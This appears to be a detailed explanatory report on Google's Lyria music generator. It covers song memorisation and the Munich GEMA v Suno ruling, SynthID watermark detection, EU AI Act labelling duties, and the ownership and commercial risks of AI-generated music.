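A music model mostly learns patterns that many songs share, such as the way a disco bass line tends to move. Memorisation happens when it also retains a particular song closely enough to reproduce it. If the same title and lyrics always came with the same tune during training, the model may learn to produce that tune when given those words, even though it does not contain an audio file of the song.

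To test whether a music model has memorised songs, researchers who know its training data can enter simple prompts and compare the output with the original songs. They also have to rule out other explanations for a match, such as chance or a prompt that described the melody. If they don't know the training data, they can measure how much probability the model assigns to each step of its output, because models tend to assign unusually high probability to material they have memorised. This usually requires access to the model's internal calculations, which Google does not offer for Lyria.

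Music tests can't require an exact match, because compression discards some detail from every recording. *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study by Roh, Novack and colleagues that the Munich court relied on, compared melody, rhythm and harmony using both software and human listeners. The study replaced a song's lyrics with nonsense that had similar sounds, rhymes and rhythm. For the ferry song, "Hold the ferry, hold the tide" might become "Sold the cherry, rolled the slide". According to the court's account of the results, Suno was especially likely to respond with music that closely resembled the original.

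This matters for Lyria because a filter that looks for copyrighted words might let the nonsense version through.

For the lawsuit, staff and lawyers for GEMA, a German organisation that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, tested versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno. For each song they entered the original lyrics, the title and a general style such as "Disco, late 70s". They gave no instructions about the melody, and repeated the same prompt until they got results they wanted to use.

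| Song | Identical prompts |
|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 |
| Total | 338 |

Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so the test would have produced 676. GEMA gave the court the most striking one for each song. It said others were also copies but did not submit them. The test therefore shows that Suno could reproduce these songs, but not how often it did so. It also provides little evidence about less famous music, which probably appears fewer times in the training data.

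Google reports no memorisation test in Lyria's model card. Specialists from outside the development team tried to make the model break Google's safety policies, but Google doesn't say whether they tried to make it reproduce existing songs. It is unclear whether anyone outside Google has tested Lyria for memorisation.

A small test that found no copying would prove little. Suppose Lyria copied a certain song once in every 176 attempts. Someone who tried ten times would have about a 94% chance of finding no copy, or (1 − 1/176)^10. It would take 526 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Those attempts would cost about $42 at 8 cents a song, but Google's filter should block a prompt containing the real lyrics, and the tester wouldn't know whether Lyria was trained on the song.

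### What the Munich court compared

GEMA sued in January 2025, and the court ruled on 31 July 2026. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs. It had taken them from YouTube by bypassing the "rolling cipher", a system that makes downloading difficult by hiding each media file's address and repeatedly changing how it generates that address.

GEMA's claim covered the compositions but not the original recordings, the singers' voices or the lyrics, so the court had to decide whether the music was recognisable.

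Suno's copies were inexact. Its version of "Forever Young" doubled the beat, used a D major chord where the original has D minor, and left out the trumpet solo at the end, but the judges still recognised the melody and how it developed from verse to chorus. In "Mambo No. 5" they recognised the constantly repeated tune and a bass that alternates between two notes. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* calls Suno's versions indistinguishable from the originals, which goes further than the court's comparison.

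Suno argued that GEMA had caused the similarity by entering the complete lyrics, which shaped the rhythm and melody. The court replied that lyrics influence where the stresses fall but don't determine the notes, chords or tempo. The same words can become a slow ballad or a fast dance track. The court's reasoning is convincing for long melodies that match closely. A stronger test would also have included songs that Suno had not trained on, to show how much similarity the lyrics alone produce.

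The court refused Suno's request for an independent expert on whether the models had memorised the songs. It considered the comparison sufficient, since Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation.

### Why the model counted as a copy

Under German law, a copy is any physical form of a work that people can perceive, directly or with a device. The court found that Suno's models met this definition because the stored parameters could produce recognisable versions of the songs. It compared the models with MP3 files, which also discard some of the sound but still count as copies.

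Suno answered that its models held only general patterns and were too small to store even 1% of the training data. The court said this was irrelevant, because GEMA had to prove only that the models had memorised six songs.

Suno also relied on the text and data mining exception. The court divided the process into preparing the data, training the model and using it. It said the exception can cover copies that a developer makes while preparing data for analysis, but not songs that remain in the finished model, because nobody needs those copies for the analysis. The judges also held that the exception didn't apply because it requires lawful access to the works, and Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection.

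The court did not entirely rule out AI training under the exception, but it said the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology. That would be a severe limit, because a developer can rarely prove that a model has memorised nothing.

The court also held that Suno could not replace a licence by meeting its duties under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

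### Who was responsible for the songs

The court held Suno responsible for the copied songs, even though GEMA's staff had typed the prompts. Suno had chosen the training data and designed the models, and the prompts did not specify the music. Repeating a prompt didn't steer the model, because each attempt started again with the same input. The outcome might be different if a user deliberately guided a model towards an existing melody through a series of changes.

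The court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno made the songs available on demand. That requires people to be able to get the songs when they choose, and a user might need 176 attempts. The court still found that Suno had communicated the songs to the public, under a broader right in German law.

### Training in the United States

The court also ruled on Suno's training of its models, even though it took place in the United States. It relied on a German law that lets collecting societies, such as GEMA, bring related claims against the same company in one court. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* points out that record labels and publishers can't use this route.

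The judges applied US law to the training and researched it themselves. They decided that all four fair use factors counted against Suno, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), a law firm's summary:

- Suno used the songs commercially to produce similar songs for listening, and had bypassed YouTube's protection to get them.
- The originals were creative works, which copyright protects more strongly than factual ones.
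- Suno's copying did not stay behind the scenes, because recognisable versions reached the public.
- Suno failed to show that its versions would not harm the market for the originals. The court mentioned YouTube tutorials on making covers of famous songs with Suno.

In 2025, two US judges had ruled differently from the Munich court, in cases about books and language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors did not claim that the model's output copied their books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, researchers could get the model to reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. The Munich court accepted that training a music model can be fair use in general, but treated Suno's recognisable songs as the crucial difference from the US cases.

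US judges do not have to follow a German court's reading of US law, and those hearing the record labels' cases against Suno may weigh the same factors differently.

### The orders and the appeals

The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs for training in the United States, storing them in its models in Germany and offering models that contain them there. It also banned the infringing versions that GEMA had submitted. Suno risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it violates the order in future, though PPC Land presented this figure as the price of unlicensed training.

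Suno must also disclose its use of four of the songs and the income from it, and owes damages for them, which the court has not yet calculated. These orders do not cover the two songs by the band Alphaville, "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". One of their three composers had not signed GEMA's agreement for the case.

The judgment was not final in mid-August, when SKW Schwarz published its summary, and Suno could still appeal.

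The same court had already ruled for GEMA against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. That case concerned song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple questions, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains. OpenAI has appealed. The question of memorisation is also before the EU's highest court in *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case over Gemini. That court's interpretation of EU law would bind the German courts and could overturn part of the Munich reasoning.

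### Could the ruling apply to Lyria?

Much of the court's reasoning could apply to any music generator. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* says that, under the ruling, training without a licence infringes copyright if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. Google also chooses its training data, designs its model and invites simple prompts, so it would struggle to blame users for a copied song. GEMA could try to sue Google in Germany over training that took place in the United States.

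A claimant would first need evidence that Lyria reproduces a song. Suno admitted training on all six works, but Google has not disclosed Lyria's training data. Google also says the musicians in *Kogon v. Google* have not identified a copied song.

Google's filters make such evidence harder to get, because GEMA's prompts contained complete lyrics, which Lyria should reject. Suno told the court that it had similar filters for lyrics and artists' names. GEMA replied that Suno had added them only after being sued, and that the memorised songs were still in the model. The court found that the filters did not excuse the copies Suno had already produced. By the court's reasoning, a song memorised in Lyria would be an illegal copy even if the filters kept every user from hearing it, unless Google had a licence or an exception applied.

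Other parts of the case depend on what Suno did. As YouTube's owner, Google did not need to bypass the site's protection, and it may have licences that Suno lacked. The finding that Suno stored copies in Germany depended on servers there, and Google has not said where it runs Lyria.

GEMA sued Suno over melodies, so Google's bans on artists' voices and copyrighted lyrics don't match that case as closely as The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* suggests. Google has not linked its filters to the case, and it had already described its policy on artists' names and its checks on finished tracks in February, five months before the judgment. The lyric filter should still stop anyone from repeating GEMA's test word for word. Google or an outside researcher could test whether it would also stop the nonsense lyrics that worked on Suno.

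## Can anyone tell that a track was made with Lyria?

Most people probably can't tell by listening, but software sometimes can. Google adds its SynthID watermark to every track from Lyria 3.5 and Lyria 3 Clip. If Google's detector finds the watermark, that is strong evidence that Google's AI produced at least part of the audio. If it finds nothing, the track could have come from a person, another company's model or Lyria.

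### What listeners can hear

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three tracks online and decide whether each was fully AI-generated. Two of them were. Deezer (2025), the streaming service that commissioned the survey, reported that 97% of participants failed. All three tracks were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

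Deezer's test doesn't quite show that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music, as its headline claimed. Participants apparently failed unless they got all three tracks right. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would do that 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of participants did. If they had the same chance of being right about each track, that chance would be about 31%, because 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.31 is roughly 0.03.

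So the participants did worse than chance, which suggests that something about these clips misled them. They may have mistaken the AI tracks for human ones, or a 55-year-old recording for an AI imitation. Deezer published no results for individual tracks, so it is hard to know which. A different set of three clips could easily have given a different figure.

Deezer also has an interest in the result, because it promotes its own detection software. The survey took place four months before Lyria 3 came out, so it is only indirect evidence about Lyria 3.5. Still, relying on hearing alone would be unwise. In the same survey, 80% of participants wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and labeling it requires a way to identify it other than by ear.

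### How SynthID marks a song

SynthID marks a track by changing the sound itself. PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* contrasts this with metadata, the separate fields in a file that hold details such as the title and artist. Converting the file to another format can remove the metadata, but the mark stays in the sound unless something damages it.

After adding the watermark to the song's spectrogram, the software converts the spectrogram back into a sound wave. Google DeepMind says it uses "audio properties" in this step to keep the watermark inaudible, but doesn't specify which ones. Audio engineers often use masking, in which a loud sound makes a quieter one of similar pitch hard to hear. For example, a cymbal crash can hide a small change that people would notice in silence.

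Google also doesn't explain how the audio detector reaches its decision. But an older textbook method shows how software can find a mark that nobody hears. Imagine dividing the spectrogram into cells, one for each frequency and moment. The software holds a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to every cell. To mark a song, it makes the +1 cells slightly stronger and the −1 cells slightly weaker. To check a song, it calculates a score:

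$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i$$

- $N$ is the number of cells.
- $w_i$ is the secret value for cell $i$, either +1 or −1.
- $x_i$ is the strength of cell $i$, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

In an unmarked song, the strengths are unrelated to the secret pattern, so the positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the score is close to 0. In a marked song, every small change pushes the score in the same direction. If each change is 0.1, the score averages 0.1.

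Suppose the detector reports a watermark whenever the score is above 0.05. It could report a watermark in a song that has none (a false alarm) or fail to find one that is there (a miss). With 10,000 independent cells, chance moves the score by about 0.01 (1 ÷ √10,000), so each mistake would happen about once in 3.5 million songs. With 1,000 cells, chance moves it by about 0.03, and each mistake would happen about 6% of the time.

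Real music would produce more errors than this, because neighbouring cells tend to rise and fall together. SynthID may also work quite differently. But the example shows why a full song is easier to check than a few seconds of it. It also shows that a higher threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

Google DeepMind says the detector can scan a track at different points and find passages that Lyria made. This helps if a producer has put ten seconds of Lyria's output into a longer recording.

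### Does the watermark survive editing?

Google DeepMind (2023) designed the watermark to survive changes such as MP3 compression but gave no error rates for them, so it isn't clear how often the detector finds the watermark after each one.

The EU has set out a longer list of changes to test. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for companies that want to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must make their marks robust, as far as is technically feasible, to three kinds of ordinary processing:

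- changes that leave everything in its place, such as compression, filtering and added noise
- changes that move the sound in time or pitch, such as cutting, stretching and pitch shifting
- playing the audio aloud and recording it again

The second kind is harder for a detector like the one in the example, because the cells no longer line up with the secret pattern. The third combines several problems, since the speaker, the room and the microphone all alter the sound. It is also common, because someone who hears a suspicious song in a shop will probably record it on a phone.

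Companies must also test their marks against deliberate attacks, including copying a mark onto other content. A copied mark could make a musician's own recording look AI-generated, which might harm the musician more than an undetected AI song harms a listener.

No recognised benchmark exists for any of this yet, so the Code lets companies rely on internal tests, which regulators can review. It also states that, for most content that can spread online, no single marking technique currently meets all the legal requirements.

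Even a perfect watermark would mark only the recording, not the composition. If a band recorded the chorus of a Lyria song with its own instruments, the new recording would contain no watermark, even though the model had written the tune.

### Checking a track in the Gemini app

Anyone signed in to the Gemini app can upload an audio file and ask whether Google's AI made it. Google added this check in February 2026, together with Lyria 3. When Google introduced the check for videos, it said that Gemini examines the soundtrack and the picture separately and can name the seconds in which it found a watermark. If an advertisement has a watermarked jingle over ordinary camera footage, Gemini should therefore report a watermark only in the audio.

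Gemini also looks for Content Credentials, metadata that records a file's origin and edits. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, files made without AI can carry them too, so their presence alone doesn't show that a track is AI-generated.

A separate website, introduced in Google's *SynthID Detector*, can highlight the parts of a file that are most likely to contain a watermark.

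A positive result in Gemini doesn't quite prove that Lyria made a song. Google also watermarks synthetic speech from its translation tool, so a human song with a translated spoken introduction could test positive. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading watermarking tools that use SynthID. If ElevenLabs put SynthID in its music, a detector would have to distinguish ElevenLabs's mark from Google's to attribute a song to Lyria.

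A negative answer is much less informative. If Gemini finds no watermark in an uploaded song, that doesn't prove a person made it. The song may have come from another generator, such as Suno. It may also have come from Lyria, with a watermark that was damaged by editing or a clip too short for a reliable result.

Gemini checks a track for SynthID but also uses its "own reasoning", as Yawili and Hamed Torres put it. A language model's assessment that a song sounds artificial is much weaker evidence than a detected watermark, so users should look for an explicit statement that Gemini found SynthID.

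### Detecting AI music without a watermark

Deezer can't rely on watermarks, because it receives music from many generators. It has used its own detector since early 2025 and has shown tags on fully AI-generated music since that June. The detector looks for characteristic traces that generators leave in audio. In November 2025 Deezer named Suno and Udio among the models it could detect, and said it could extend detection to almost any similar tool if it had enough examples. It had also made progress on detecting music from generators that the detector had not been trained on.

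Deezer removes songs it tags as fully AI-generated from its automatic recommendations and leaves them out of its editors' playlists, so a human musician whose song is wrongly tagged can lose listeners.

The number of false alarms depends on how much of the music is AI-made. Take an invented detector that catches 95% of AI tracks and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and suppose it checks 100,000 tracks, of which 1,000 are AI-made:

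| | AI-made | Human-made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 1,980 | 2,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 97,020 | 97,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 2,930 flagged tracks, or 32%, are AI-made. The other two-thirds are by human musicians, who would be falsely accused even though the detector classifies about 98% of all the tracks correctly. This happens because there are 99 times as many human tracks as AI tracks, so even a small error rate on human tracks produces more flags than the AI tracks do.

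The same invented detector would do much better with new uploads. In November 2025 Deezer reported that 34% of the tracks it received each day were fully AI-generated. At that share, about 96% of the detector's flags would be correct. A service that scans its old catalogue therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate than one that checks only new arrivals. If the detector wrongly flagged only one human-made track in 10,000, 99% of its flags would be correct even in the first pool.

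The Commission's Code calls this kind of software forensic detection and treats it as an optional addition to watermarks, because in June 2026 the software was not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements. Companies may restrict the results to verified experts.

Streaming services can also ask uploaders to declare their use of AI. A declaration can include details that software may miss, such as a human singing over a Lyria backing track. But people who upload AI music to deceive listeners or collect royalties have a reason to lie. Some honest uploaders, such as a label employee who receives a finished recording from a producer, won't know whether AI was used.

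| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID | That a model which uses the watermark made or edited some of the audio | Finds no other AI music |
| Signed metadata | Which tool made the file | Can disappear when the file changes format |
| Forensic detector | That the audio resembles the output of AI models | Can accuse human musicians |
| Uploader's label | How someone made the track | Depends on honesty |

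### What EU law requires from Google

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains four transparency obligations, two of which matter for generated music. A provider, the company that supplies an AI system, must mark the system's output so that software can identify it. A deployer, someone who uses the system in a professional activity, must tell people about certain realistic fakes.

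The marking rule covers music. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give generating a song as an example and include instrumental music. Tracks that mix AI and human material also count. The guidelines show how the Commission reads the law, but they are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can give a final interpretation.

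Providers must mark the content and also give people who may encounter it a way to detect the marks. A company that offers Lyria inside its own product, under its own name, is a provider too. It can rely on Google's watermark but remains responsible for showing that it complies.

Google signed the Code on 24 July 2026. Massin supported the Code's aims but warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have found the Code adequate, so companies can use it to show that they comply, according to *You Talkin’ to Me* by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

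Under the Code, audio files must have at least two layers of marking: an inaudible watermark, such as SynthID, and digitally signed metadata, which shows whether anyone has tampered with it. Google's developer guide for Lyria 3.5 mentions only the watermark, though Google may add the metadata without documenting it there.

Google must also offer its detector for free, and the results must show whether they are based on a watermark, metadata or something else. That should make it easier to tell a detected watermark from Gemini's own reasoning.

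By 2 February 2027, companies that sign must make their watermark detectors work together. They could, for example, put a public signal in each file that shows which detector to use, or share a single detector. A listener might then check a song once and learn whether any of these companies' models made it. Music from companies outside the system could still go undetected.

#### The transition period

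An amendment to the AI Act gave existing systems more time to comply with the marking rule. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026, while newer ones had to comply at once.

Lyria 3.5 reached Flow Music on 29 July, four days before the cut-off, and the Gemini app on 4 September, after it. But the rule concerns AI systems, and the Gemini app had offered music since February, so Google could argue that it had only put a new model into an existing system. A regulator could reply that the upgrade created a new system.

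The question now matters only for tracks made before 2 December, because the same rule has applied to old and new systems since then. Google was already watermarking Lyria's output, so any gap was probably in the metadata or the detector.

Breaking the transparency rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

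### Does a jingle in an advertisement need a label?

Suppose a bakery in Dublin makes a 20-second jingle in Gemini and uses it in a radio advertisement. Google is the provider and has to mark the audio. The bakery uses Gemini for business, so it is a deployer. The radio station only broadcasts the advertisement, so it is neither.

If the bakery had hired an advertising agency and let it make all the decisions about AI, the agency would be the deployer instead. Someone who makes a birthday song for a friend is not a deployer, because the rule doesn't cover personal, non-professional use.

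The bakery must label its AI-made jingle only if the jingle is a deep fake. The AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated audio, images or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly to include a person who could plausibly exist, and it counts a voice as a personal characteristic. The audience's expectations also matter. The table applies the guidelines to five versions of the jingle.

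| Version of the jingle | Is it a deep fake? |
|---|---|
| Accordion and guitar, no singing | Probably not |
| Cartoon mice singing about bread | Probably not |
| A realistic but invented singer | Unclear |
| A song in a famous artist's recognisable style | Probably |
| A copy of a celebrity's voice recommending the bakery | Yes |

The mice resemble those in one of the Commission's examples, an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese, and nobody would take them for real.

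The invented singer is the difficult case and probably the most common. The voice could be a real person's, and listeners may assume it is. But they may not care who sings a jingle, and may not take the singing as a statement about the bakery. A fake customer praising the bread would be more clearly misleading, because listeners might believe someone had tried it.

The guidelines list AI-generated music that resembles an existing artist's individual style as an example of a creative deep fake. Gemini treats an artist's name in a prompt as inspiration for a similar style, so a user could create a duty to disclose by naming a singer. A lighter rule for artistic works allows the notice to appear beside the work, for instance in its description. Advertisements qualify for this rule only if they are evidently creative, and purely commercial content doesn't qualify.

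If the bakery needs a label, it can't rely on SynthID, because listeners would need software to find it. The Code calls for a short spoken notice at the start, in English or the language of the advertisement. If the jingle plays on a phone or television, the bakery should also show an "AI" label on the screen.

A two-second spoken notice would take up a tenth of the bakery's advertisement. The bakery might prefer to use an instrumental or hire a singer. If it ignored the rule and had annual turnover of €500,000, it could be fined up to €15,000.

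## Who owns a track made in Gemini, and may it be sold?

Google lets people sell the music they make in Gemini, but this permission doesn't make them the owners. Ownership depends on copyright law, and in the United States a song made entirely from a prompt probably has no owner, so other people can copy and sell it too.

### What Google allows

In its September announcement, Google suggested using Lyria 3.5 for video backing tracks, brand jingles and ringtones. Its general terms of service do not ban selling generated content. On ownership, Google (2026) writes only that it "won't claim ownership over that content". 9to5Google's *Google updates Terms of Service for 2024* (2024) reports that Google added this promise to its main terms that year and gave the example of a poem by Gemini, which a user could publish in a book without a licence from Google.

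Google gives up its own claim to own a track made in Gemini, but it doesn't transfer any rights to the user or guarantee that any exist.

Google also bars users from using the output to develop machine learning models or misleading others into thinking a person created it. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) similarly forbids deceptive claims that generated content is solely human work. A composer could therefore sell a bakery a jingle made in Gemini, but could not pretend to have written and played it.

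Users who type their own lyrics into the app keep the copyright in them, but Google gets a free, worldwide, non-exclusive licence to use and adapt the lyrics to run and improve its services and to develop new ones. This matters to a buyer who wants exclusive rights, because Google already has some rights to the lyrics.

Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), developers are responsible for how they use the output and for how anyone they share it with uses it. Google does not use prompts or results from paid API services to improve its products. Lyria 3.5 has no free tier in the API, so a songwriter's unreleased lyrics have more protection there than under the general terms.

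It is less clear which rules apply to Flow Music. According to rgb.ir's *Google Flow Music, formerly Riffusion*, the platform's terms link leads to Google's general terms. But in June ClipJury (2026), a site that rates the legal risks of AI tools, found terms on the old Riffusion website that allowed only non-commercial use of the output. It could not confirm the current rules. Google's general terms probably govern new songs, since Google now runs the service. Anyone who wants to sell a song made before Google bought the platform should look for the terms from that time.

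Distributors can be stricter than Google. TuneCore accepts AI music only if the model's developer trained it on fully licensed data. It partners with Flow Music, so it evidently thinks that Google's service qualifies. But Forsgren described Lyria 3 Pro's training data in Google's usual, broader wording, which does not rule out unlicensed recordings. It is unclear whether TuneCore would accept a track from the Gemini app, even though the app and Flow Music run the same model.

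### Why a prompt isn't enough in the United States

US copyright protects only works with a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule by trying to register an image and listing his software, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

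Thaler's case did not settle the most important question for Gemini users, which is how much a person must contribute when using AI for the work to be copyrighted. The appeals court did not decide this because Thaler's application named no human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which does not amount to endorsing the ruling.

The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report on copyrightability that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system determines how they are expressed. The Office's example was a long prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The system filled in details the prompt didn't specify, such as the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and gave the cat a human hand that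 wasn't in the prompt.

The Office considers that repeatedly revising a prompt doesn't change this. It compared the process to re-rolling dice, because users get more results to choose from but no more control over how the system produces each one. Sonilo is more optimistic than the Office's report, and says that specific, detailed prompts can support a claim to authorship.

The ferry prompt specifies the tempo, key, instruments and timing of each section, but none of the notes in the tune. That makes the Office's conclusion convincing for Lyria, although judges don't have to follow it. The artist Jason Allen sued the Office in 2024 for refusing to register an image he had developed through at least 624 prompts.

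### The rules in the UK and the EU

Since 1988, UK law has treated the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated musical work as its author if the work has no human author. The copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the computer made the work. At first sight, this gives a British Gemini user rights that an American user lacks.

But the user only typed the prompt, while Google built and runs the model, so either could be the person who made the arrangements. In a 2006 case about a video game, a judge ruled that the on-screen images belonged to the developer, not the player. If a court took the same view of Lyria, Google would own the song. Its promise not to claim ownership wouldn't help the user sue someone who copied the song, because Google hasn't transferred its rights.

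The rule also conflicts with the requirement that a musical work be original. British courts now define originality as the author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how a song without a human author could meet that test. In December 2024 the UK government consulted on abolishing the rule, and in March 2026 it proposed doing so, but abolition requires legislation.

The EU uses the same test of originality and has no special rule for computer-generated works. Its highest court looks for free and creative choices that reflect the author's personality. Choosing "folk-pop" from a menu is very unlikely to qualify. A long, precise prompt is more likely to qualify, but the outcome is uncertain.

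In the UK and the EU, the producer of a sound recording also has rights in the recording itself, without having to show any creativity. A user might therefore be able to stop people copying the audio file even if nobody owns the tune. It is unclear whether these rights cover audio generated by a model, and whether the producer would be the user or Google.

### Three songs

The table applies the US Copyright Office's approach to three tracks and shows what copyright would probably cover.

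| Track | Words | Tune | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jingle from the prompt "a cheerful song about a bakery" | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The ferry song, with the user's own chorus lyrics | The chorus | Nothing | Nothing |
| A generated track that a singer rearranges and sings over | Whatever the singer wrote | Whatever the singer wrote | The singing, and the new arrangement if it is creative enough |

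The jingle's maker supplied only a subject and a mood. In the EU the result would probably be the same, apart from possible rights in the recording. The UK's 1988 rule gives the maker a better chance of ownership, at least until Parliament changes the rule.

The ferry song's user wrote four lines and would own them even without Lyria. In the Suno case, however, the Munich court reasoned that lyrics don't determine the notes, which weakens any claim that a user who supplies lyrics has also written the tune.

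Those four lines still give the user some control over the track. Anyone who copies the whole recording also copies the chorus, so the user can object. A rival who removed or replaced the words could use the tune freely. The lyrics may also affect royalties. In October 2025 the North American collecting societies ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN announced that they would register songs that combine human and AI work, but not songs made entirely by AI.

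For the third track, suppose a singer moves a generated song's chorus to the start, cuts the accordion and records a new melody over the verse. Copyright would cover the new melody and the recorded voice in all three places, because neither depends on how the law treats prompts. It could also cover the singer's choice and order of the parts, but not the generated guitar. Trimming a silence or turning up the volume would not be enough for copyright.

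If the singer had kept the model's melody, other people could record their own versions of it without paying. A singer who registers the song in the United States must disclose any substantial AI-generated parts and claim only the rest.

### What a business risks

Generated music appeals to businesses partly because using famous songs without permission can be expensive. In August 2026 Sony Music filed a $58.8 million claim against the US supermarket chain Kroger over 392 songs in social media posts, PPC Land reported. That is $150,000 a song, the most a US court can normally award per work for wilful infringement. A bakery that uses a jingle made in Gemini doesn't need a licence for a famous recording, but it takes on other risks.

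One risk is that a competitor copies the jingle. Suppose a bakery in Ohio plays its jingle on the radio for a year, and the bakery across the street then uses the same recording in its own advertisement. The first bakery would probably have no copyright claim. It might have a trade mark claim, because trade mark law can protect a sound that customers associate with one business, whoever or whatever composed it. An advertising agency has a related problem if its contract promises the client the copyright in a jingle, because it can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist.

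Another user might also get a similar jingle without copying anything. Developers agree that Google "may generate the same or similar content for others". Lyria's random starting noise makes an identical song unlikely, but two bakeries that start from the same template and ask for the same mood could get tracks that customers confuse. Even a valid copyright wouldn't solve this, because it doesn't stop someone from independently creating a similar track.

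The jingle might also resemble an existing song closely enough for the song's owner to sue. Under US law, the owner doesn't have to prove that the bakery knew about the resemblance. The bakery might recover nothing from Google, because Google gives no warranty that its output is free of infringement. Google also caps its total liability at $200 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is higher.

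The bakery could also have to pay Google. Anyone who uses Google's services for trade counts as a business user, and business users must cover Google's costs if a third party takes legal action over their unlawful use of a service.

### Who gets an indemnity

Google offers some paying business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover losses from lawsuits. Google Cloud says eligible customers get it without changing their contracts. But the general terms and the additional API terms don't include an indemnity for users whose tracks infringe.

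In April 2026, Google's list of services covered by its indemnity included its image and video models, Imagen and Veo, when customers used finished versions through its cloud platform (Google Cloud, 2026). The list did not include Lyria. That month, *Build music generation into your apps with Lyria 3 models* (Gupta and Miyara, 2026) assured businesses of the models' "commercial safety" by citing Google's rights to the training material, its filters and its watermark, but offered no indemnity. Lyria 3 was still a preview, which may explain why. Google has since replaced the list, so a business would need to check whether the current one includes Lyria 3.5.

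Preview status can also affect whether cloud customers may sell a track. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, they may normally use previews only for testing and may not share the output with third parties. Google exempts Lyria 3 Clip and Lyria 3 Pro. It doesn't list Lyria 3.5 among the exemptions, perhaps because it doesn't classify the model as a preview on that platform or doesn't offer it there. The restrictions don't apply to people who use the Gemini app under the general terms.

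Vids looks like the safest Google product for a company that wants a soundtrack, because it is on the April list. Gemini in Workspace is also on the list, but it is unclear whether that covers songs made in the Gemini app with a work account.

Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, a collection of contract clauses, includes an undated copy of Google's indemnity. Under that version, even covered customers qualify only if they pay for the service, so free use and promotional credits don't count. The indemnity also excludes trade mark claims, output that the customer should have known was probably infringing, and any use after the rights holder has complained.

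The indemnity also covers only unmodified output. A business that rearranges a generated track and adds its own singing gains some copyright but may lose the indemnity. It can keep the indemnity by leaving the track alone, but a competitor may then be free to copy the music.

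## What does easy music generation do to musicians and streaming services?

People now upload huge amounts of AI-generated music, but few listeners play it. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, yet such music accounts for only 1% to 3% of its streams, and most of those streams have been fake. Musicians may have more to lose outside streaming, in work such as jingles and background music.

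### What Deezer counts

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives Deezer's figures as of October. On peak days, AI tracks make up more than half of the music delivered to the service. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of these tracks were fraudulent, meaning they came from bots or other tricks rather than from listeners.

The table shows how fast the uploads grew. It combines Deezer's own numbers with those in articles from TechCentral.ie (2026) and WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. The last column is calculated from the other two.

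| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – |

The number of other tracks hardly changed, so the AI tracks added to the music people were already uploading rather than replacing it.

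Deezer's totals don't quite match its daily figures. It detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves about 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or an average of 118,000 a day. The totals may also include older AI tracks that Deezer found in its catalogue.

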